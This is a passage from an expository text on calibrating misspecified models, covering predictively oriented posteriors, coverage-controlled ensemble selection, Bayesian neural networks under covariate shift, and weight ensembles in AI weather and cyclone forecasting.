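Ordinary Bayesian fitting looks for the parameter set that explains all the data best. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, look for the distribution over parameter sets whose combined forecast explains the data best. Let Q be any distribution over parameter sets. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

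−(1/n) Σ average over Q of [log p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q, prior)/n

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. The predictively oriented (PRO) posterior, in its simplest form, minimises

−(1/n) Σ log [average over Q of p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q, prior)/n

The only change is that the logarithm now comes after the averaging. The ordinary version penalizes a parameter set for every observation it explains badly, whereas the PRO version adds little penalty for an observation as long as some of the members explain it.

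A follow-up paper, *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026), includes a test with 100 observations, half scattered around −1.5 and half around +1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model is a single normal distribution with an unknown mean and the same standard deviation. The best single mean is about 0, which is 7.5 standard deviations from both groups. The ordinary posterior settles there with a standard deviation of 0.02, so it forecasts values that hardly ever occur. Compared with a normal distribution centred on each observation's own group, a mean of 0 lowers the log density by about 28 units per observation, and a mean of 1.5 lowers it by 56 on average. An even mixture of −1.5 and +1.5 lowers it by only 0.69. The PRO posterior therefore puts members near both values, and keeps them there however many observations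 arrive.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that the method behaves much like the ordinary one when the model is right. They also prove that it forecasts better than the ordinary one in large samples when some mixture of parameter sets predicts better than any single set. The forecast's coverage is guaranteed to approach its stated level only if some mixture reproduces the true distribution of the data. Mixing can only add spread, so the method does not help if the assumed errors are already too large.

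#### Evidence from real data

The 2025 paper tested the method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The task was to predict each object's redshift, the stretching of its light by the expansion of the universe, from its colours and brightness. The redshifts had a long upper tail that the regression model could not reproduce. On held-out objects, the ordinary posterior's intervals were too narrow above the 90 per cent level, and the PRO posterior's coverage was far better.

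McLatchie and colleagues (2026) tested the PRO posterior on measurements of how many neutrons scatter at each angle when fired at calcium-40 nuclei. An exact calculation would have to follow 41 interacting particles, so physicists use a simplified model with seven parameters, which is certainly misspecified. The ordinary posterior's 68 per cent interval covered only half of the observations. Replacing the likelihood with a loss that limits the influence of outliers did not help, because the model's errors were systematic. McLatchie and colleagues report that the PRO posterior gave a much more faithful spread. It also put the parameter that sets how sharp the edge of the nucleus is within the range physicists usually accept, 0.6 to 0.8 femtometres, while the ordinary posterior put much of its probability below that range. The coverage test used the same measurements as the fit, so the agreement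 on this parameter is perhaps the better evidence.

White and colleagues tried a similar method on a model of a pollutant spreading through porous ground and also got better uncertainty estimates than with standard fitting. They call their work preliminary.

#### What a member means now

Under the PRO posterior, each ensemble member is one component of a useful mixture. Its weight roughly reflects the share of the data that it describes best, not the probability that it is true, so no single member need fit the whole record.

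In the example with two groups, suppose each day's value comes from either group at random. The share of members above some level is then a good forecast for a single day. But each member stays near −1.5 or +1.5 all month, so the members' 30-day averages have a standard deviation of 1.5. The real averages have a standard deviation of 0.28, because the days mostly cancel. To reproduce this, the forecaster would have to draw a new member for every day. If the system stays in one group for weeks at a time, neither procedure is right. McLatchie and colleagues assume independent data in their theory, although they found that the method also worked well on two sets of spatially dependent data.

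The PRO posterior also protects less against small, smooth errors. By a rough calculation for the machine, unlimited data between 0.1 and 4 would leave the slope with a standard deviation of about 0.02 instead of zero. The forecast at an effort of 6 would be 3.4 give or take 0.2, which is still too high. The method adds only the spread needed to explain the training data, and the line was nearly adequate over that range.

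The PRO posterior was hard to compute at first because it has no explicit density, so standard MCMC could not sample it. It also has no simple rule for adding one new observation. The 2026 paper solves the first problem by sampling m parameter sets together, with the average of their densities as the likelihood. The approximation error falls in proportion to 1/m. On crime statistics from 85 French regions in the 1830s, 16 sets were enough to predict held-out regions better than the ordinary posterior did. With 256 sets, standard MCMC took about four hours and a specialised sampler about two minutes. A slow river or climate model would still take a lot of computing time, because each sampling step needs many model runs.

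### Choosing members for their coverage

Byun, Yoon and Chang (2026), in *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration*, leave the posterior mostly alone and choose which of its members to keep. The aim is a band that misses a stated share of observations, 10 per cent in their tests. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train a neural network on 150,000 simulated records with artificial discrepancies added, so that it can quickly produce an approximate posterior for any record.
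2. Draw 100 parameter sets from the network's posterior for the real record, run the model with each, and add a new artificial discrepancy to each run.
3. For each of these 100 synthetic records, draw an ensemble, keep only its most central or most probable members, and count how often the record falls outside their band.
4. Find the smallest selection for which the average miss rate is at most 9.1 per cent. The margin below 10 per cent allows for having only 100 records.
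5. Make the same selection from the real record's ensemble.

This relies on conformal risk control, which guarantees an average miss rate of at most 10 per cent if the real record is exchangeable with the synthetic ones, meaning that it looks like one more draw from the same process. The third step needs a separate posterior for every synthetic record, so the method uses a neural network instead of MCMC.

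Byun and colleagues applied the method to a 2010 measles outbreak in Malawi, using an epidemic model with 21 age groups and six unknown parameters. They compared the method with a Kennedy–O'Hagan fit by MCMC and counted misses only in weeks with at least 300 cases.

| Method | Share of weeks missed (target 10%) | Average width of band (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Most central members, chosen for coverage | 13.8% | 2,540 |
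| Most probable members, chosen for coverage | 13.8% | 3,157 |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan fit | 3.4% | 3,527 |
| Network's posterior, most probable 90% kept | 0% | 6,079 |

Choosing members for coverage cut the width of the network's own band by more than half in the first case and by nearly half in the second. The original ensembles were too wide, which a forecaster might not expect from a misspecified model. Uncertainty about which part of the fit belongs to the discrepancy can widen a posterior far more than is necessary for the forecast.

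The coverage figures are weaker evidence than they look. They represent 4 and 1 missed weeks out of 29. Even if the weeks were independent, the standard error of the miss rate would be 5.6 percentage points, so neither figure differs clearly from the target. Byun and colleagues also scored weeks that were in the record used to fit the ensemble, so the test measures how well the bands describe the outbreak, not how well they would have forecast it.

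Byun and colleagues' simulated benchmark had 200 repetitions and gives better evidence about the average miss rate. The two selections missed 12.2 and 7.2 per cent of points, with bands about a fifth as wide as those of the Kennedy–O'Hagan fit, which missed none. But the first selection missed about 20 per cent or more in a quarter of the repetitions. The guarantee covers an average over records and over time, so it does not cover the peak week of a single outbreak. It also requires the artificial discrepancies to resemble the real one, and Byun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this from a single record.

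The missed weeks helped diagnose the model's misfit. They clustered around the peak and in the late decline, because the real outbreak fell away less symmetrically than any curve the model could produce. A retained member is best read as part of a band with a tuned width, because after selection it can no longer be interpreted as a draw from a probability distribution.

### A drier decade than any in the record

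All four repairs estimate the size of the model's errors from the training period or take it from the modeller's assumptions. The evaporation example shows what happens when the forecast period falls outside the range of the training period. Real runoff is the rainfall minus 600 millimetres, but the model assumes runoff is a fixed share c of the rain. Suppose the record has one decade with 1,000 millimetres of rain a year and one with 800, and the forecast is for a decade with 700. The true runoff in that decade will be 100 millimetres a year.

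| Method | Result of the fit | Forecast runoff (true 100 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | c close to 0.34 | about 240 mm |
| Down-weighted likelihood | c centred on 0.34, more spread | centred on 240 mm, wider band |
| PRO posterior, with an assumed error of 20 mm | members near 0.40 and near 0.25 | about 280 mm and 175 mm |
| Discrepancy depending on rainfall, with c at 0.34 | correction of +59 mm in wet years, −73 mm in dry ones | 100 to 240 mm |

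Selecting members for coverage cannot help either, because the band can never reach beyond the members of the original ensemble.

Only the discrepancy term can correct the forecast, and only if the modeller assumes that the discrepancy changes very smoothly with rainfall, so that its trend between 800 and 1,000 millimetres continues down to 700. If the modeller instead assumes that the correlation fades quickly, the correction disappears and the forecast returns to 240. Two decades of data cannot determine which assumption is right.

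One group of members in the PRO posterior fits the wet decade and the other fits the dry one, which suggests that the model is missing a process that depends on rainfall. If the modeller adds an evaporation term, both decades give 600 millimetres and the forecast is 100.

When the missing process is only partly understood, White and colleagues recommend adding an uncertain correction to the model's equations and fitting its parameters along with the model's own. In their pollutant model, combining such a correction with prediction-oriented fitting gave better uncertainty estimates and less biased parameters than standard fitting.

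## Using neural-network weights as the members

A modeller who cannot write down the missing process can fit a neural network instead. The network has no equations for evaporation or friction and learns the relation between inputs and outputs from the record. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the results and applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, sum). Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights are the parameters, so in principle the same method applies, with one run of the network for each set of weights drawn from the posterior.

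### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

HYMOD has five parameters, and the calibration of FaIR varied 45. Google DeepMind's weather network, described in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), has about 180 million. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, but each MCMC step needs the likelihood of the whole training record. Ordinary training, which only looks for one good set of weights, would already take a single specialised chip about 490 days. The 100,000 steps that MCMC often needs would therefore take too much computation.

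Researchers have sampled the posteriors of much smaller networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior density to make long moves that it seldom rejects. For larger networks, they use cheaper approximations:

- Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, often an independent normal distribution for each weight, which loses the correlations between weights.
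- SWAG fits a normal distribution to the sets of weights that training passes through in its late stages.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during training and again in every forecast run.
- Deep ensembles train the same network several times from different random starting weights and keep all the results.

Each neural-network member also has to be a complete set of weights, partly because two networks can make identical forecasts with their units in a different order. Mixing weights from the two could produce a network that forecasts differently from both.

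### Does a deep ensemble sample the posterior?

Training a network with a penalty on large weights is equivalent to searching for the weights with the highest posterior density under a normal prior centred on zero. A deep ensemble repeats that search from several starting points. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that the result approximates Bayesian averaging. A neural network's posterior has many separate regions of good fits, so a few searches that end in different regions can capture more of the variety in the forecasts than a method that explores one region thoroughly.

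The trend line shows the weakness of this argument. If a modeller fits it a hundred times by least squares, starting each search from a random slope, every search ends at the same slope, so the ensemble has no spread even though the posterior standard deviation is 0.021 per year. Restarts produce scatter only when training can reach different answers, but the data can leave the slope uncertain even when every search finds the same one. Adding fresh artificial noise to the observations before each fit, as in the sea-level bootstrap, would restore the spread of 0.021 per year.

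Even when the answers differ, the number of members in each region depends on how many starting points lead there, not on the region's posterior probability. Wild and colleagues worked out a formal link between deep ensembles and Bayesian methods in 2023, but that does not make every deep ensemble a posterior sample. Alet and colleagues say they apply the idea "informally". A deep ensemble is best read as a sample of the networks that a training procedure produces, and only tests against outcomes can show whether its spread is a good measure of uncertainty.

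### A closer approximation that forecast worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a closer approximation to the true posterior can give much worse forecasts when the inputs change. On small-image classification, they compared near-exact posterior samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a single fitted network and with deep ensembles of ten. The test images included corrupted versions of the kind of image used in training.

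On clean photographs, the posterior average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the single network. On the most heavily pixelated ones, it was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the single network. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the posterior average of one design was almost 20 points behind. With fog added to the digits, one version did no better than guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90 per cent.

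#### An example with two inputs

A network with a single unit is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose it forecasts

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₁ is a rainfall reading and x₂ comes from a second sensor that read zero throughout the training period. The weight w₂ was always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood is the same for every value of it, and its posterior is exactly its prior. Let that prior be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the data fix w₁ at 1. In the forecast period x₁ is 1, so y should be 1, but the second sensor develops a fault and reads 3.

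| Method | Value of w₂ | Mean forecast (true 1) | Standard deviation of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fitted network | 0 | 1 | none |
| Deep ensemble | 0 in every member | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior sample | random, standard deviation 1 | 1.76 | 2.1 |

The data do not constrain w₂, so the penalty on large weights pushes it to zero in the fitted networks. Without the penalty, w₂ would stay at its random starting value, and a deep ensemble would scatter much as the posterior sample does. About 37 per cent of the posterior members forecast zero, and the others range widely. The errors do not cancel, because the bent function cuts off low forecasts at zero and keeps the high ones. In a linear model they would cancel and the mean would still be 1, though the members would scatter even more.

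Inputs that are always zero are rare outside images with black borders, but Izmailov and colleagues prove that any exact linear relation among the inputs has the same effect. If two neighbouring rain gauges always gave the same reading in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Suppose the sum is 1 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. On a day when the gauges read 12 and 8, the single fitted network weights them equally and forecasts 10. The posterior members' forecasts have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.8.

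To test the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digit images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise hurt the posterior average's predictions but hardly affected the single network's. When they added the noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two performed about equally well.

Here part of the posterior does not narrow with more training data unless the new data break the relation among the inputs. Very small training sets can cause the same problem, because some combinations of inputs stay constant by chance. The friction example had the opposite fault, since its posterior narrowed around a wrong value.

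#### The remedy and its price

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior for the first-layer weights whose variance along each direction is proportional to how much the training inputs varied in that direction, plus a small constant. If that constant is 0.0001, w₂ in the example has a prior standard deviation of 0.01, and the faulty reading of 3 shifts a typical member's prediction by only 0.03. In their tests, this prior made posterior averaging competitive with deep ensembles, although it still did worse than a single network on photographs with altered contrast. Sharpening the whole posterior, the opposite of giving the data less weight, improved results little on average.

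The remedy assumes that an input which never varied in training does not matter. That is right for a faulty sensor and for corrupted photographs, where the corruption does not change the correct label. But suppose x₂ is the water released from a dam that stayed closed throughout the training period. The river does depend on x₂, but the training data cannot show how strongly. The wide scatter of the posterior sample is then appropriate, whereas every member of the deep ensemble ignores the release, so their forecasts agree.

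Later evidence from river flows is consistent with this worry. The spread of Gallant and Wilson's ten-network deep ensemble fell furthest short of its errors at flows above the training record, though missing processes and the sorting by observed flow could explain part of the gap. Still, a forecaster who chooses a deep ensemble because its average stays fairly accurate on unfamiliar inputs should not expect its spread to reflect larger errors there.

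### Four networks and 32 random numbers

Weight ensembles are now used daily in weather forecasting. The functional generative network (FGN) system that Alet and colleagues described in 2025 consists of four networks trained separately from different random starts. Each produces 14 members, for an ensemble of 56.

Four sets of weights could not describe the uncertainty of the weather by themselves, so every member also has its own random numbers. At each six-hour step, the system draws 32 of them, and they adjust the scaling inside the network's layers. This is equivalent to shifting the weights:

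θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ* is one network's central set of weights, ε holds the 32 random numbers, and Δ is a learned matrix that turns ε into changes in the weights. A member keeps the same θ* and Δ for all 15 days but draws a new ε at each of the 60 steps. The choice among the four networks represents uncertainty about the weights, and ε acts as process noise.

The distribution of weights produced by ε is not a posterior, because training chooses θ* and Δ to minimise the CRPS, a proper score, of the resulting forecasts. The forecast spread from ε therefore has to match the spread of real outcomes, and it would not shrink to zero with unlimited data as a posterior's spread does. The method is closer to the PRO posterior, which is also a distribution over parameters chosen so that the combined forecast scores well.

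Alet and colleagues compared smaller versions of their model with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model with one set of weights, to see how much the design itself contributed.

| Version of FGN | Sets of weights | Time step | Average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained one step ahead | 1 | 12 hours | 2.7% |
| Small, trained up to eight steps ahead | 1 | 12 hours | 4.0% |
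| Full system | 4 | 6 hours | 6.5% |

A single set of weights achieved more than half of the improvement. The remaining 2.5 points came from combining a larger network, a shorter time step and four sets of weights, so the extra sets probably contributed less than 2.5 points. The full system's spread closely matched its error at all lead times, but the paper does not report how much of that spread came from differences between the networks and how much from the random numbers. Each network learns to produce well-spread forecasts on its own, so differences between networks may add little.

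Alet and colleagues found in the validation year that one of the networks originally trained for the system gave unstable forecasts, so they discarded it and trained a replacement from another random start. This was sensible, since a bad network would have supplied a quarter of the ensemble, but it is another reason not to treat the four networks as random draws from a posterior.

### The cyclone model of 2026

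WeatherNext Cyclones, the tropical cyclone model published in *Nature* in August 2026, uses the same design and adds historical cyclone records to the training data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) build ensembles of two sizes from four sets of weights. The 50-member ensemble has 12 members from each network plus one more from each of the first two, and the 1,000-member ensemble has 250 from each network. The other source of randomness is again a vector of 32 numbers.

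On general weather variables in 2023, the average CRPS was 10.8 per cent better than that of the physics-based ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), equivalent to about 26 hours of extra lead time. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning. By September 2026, the company's cyclone forecasts had the most accurate tracks of any publicly available guidance that season, according to Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Google was by then also showing an experimental 64-member ensemble from a successor, which uses recent satellite data and forecasts hour by hour, according to the abstract of *WeatherNext 3*.

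These results show how skillful the whole system is, but not how much it gains from having four networks. A referee raised this in the *Peer Review File* (2026) and asked for a test with fewer networks to show that four was a reasonable compromise.

The number of networks matters most for the large ensemble. Suppose differences between the four networks account for 10 per cent of the forecast variance. The mean of 1,000 members then has a variance of 0.1/4 + 0.9/1,000, or 0.026 times the forecast variance, which makes it only as precise as the mean of about 39 independent members. Running more members from the same four networks would barely improve that precision. The extra members still help describe the randomness within each network, which accounts for the other 90 per cent of the variance in this example.

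### Ensembles from 29 separately trained networks

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, relied much more on the weights. They trained 29 networks from scratch, each with 1.1 billion weights, to minimise squared error. The networks use no internal random numbers, so each one always produces the same forecast from a given starting state.

The starting state is also randomized. Mahesh and colleagues ran each network from a slightly disturbed state, subtracted the undisturbed run, rescaled the difference and repeated the process over the preceding time steps. The result, called a bred vector, represents the fastest-growing errors. Adding it to the starting state and subtracting it gives two members per network, or 58 in all.

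They also measured how much the networks and the starting states each contribute to the spread, using one forecast a week through 2018. With 29 networks and a single undisturbed starting state, the spread was too small early in the forecast because the ensemble did not represent errors in the observed weather. With one network and 58 disturbed starting states, it was too small at three to five days. Combining the two brought the ratio of spread to error close to 1 at longer lead times. Varying the weights is therefore necessary for enough spread from about the third day, at least for networks that contain no other randomness.

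Mahesh and colleagues chose 29 networks because the spread at five days levelled off at about that number. This indicates that adding more networks of the same kind would change the spread little, but it doesn't rule out errors that all the networks share. Four networks would give a much rougher estimate of the spread. If the forecasts are normally distributed, the estimated variance has a sampling error of about 82 per cent with four networks, compared with 27 per cent with 29.

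| System | Sets of weights | Members | Other randomness | Contribution of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 4 | 56 | 32 random numbers at every step | probably less than 2.5 of the 6.5 points gained in CRPS |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 4 | 50 or 1,000 | 32 random numbers at every step | not isolated by the comparisons above |
| Huge Ensembles | 29 | 58 or 7,424 | disturbed starting states | needed for enough spread at 3–5 days |

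The ensemble with more sets of weights did not forecast better. In tests on 2020, the 58-member ensemble was about 12 to 18 hours behind ECMWF's on four of five variables and level with it on the fifth. The comparison with FGN is indirect because the networks differ in design, training and test year, but training for a probabilistic score and adding randomness at every step seem to help more than using more networks.

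*Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used the 29 networks with 128 bred vectors each to produce 7,424 members for each day of summer 2023, enough to study weather too rare to appear in an ordinary ensemble. That summer was also a modest test of changed inputs, because it was then the hottest on record and the training data ended before 2017. The smaller ensemble's forecasts of extremes were reliable. However, the change was far milder than in the corrupted images, and FGN's test on 2023 was milder still because its training data ran to the end of 2022.
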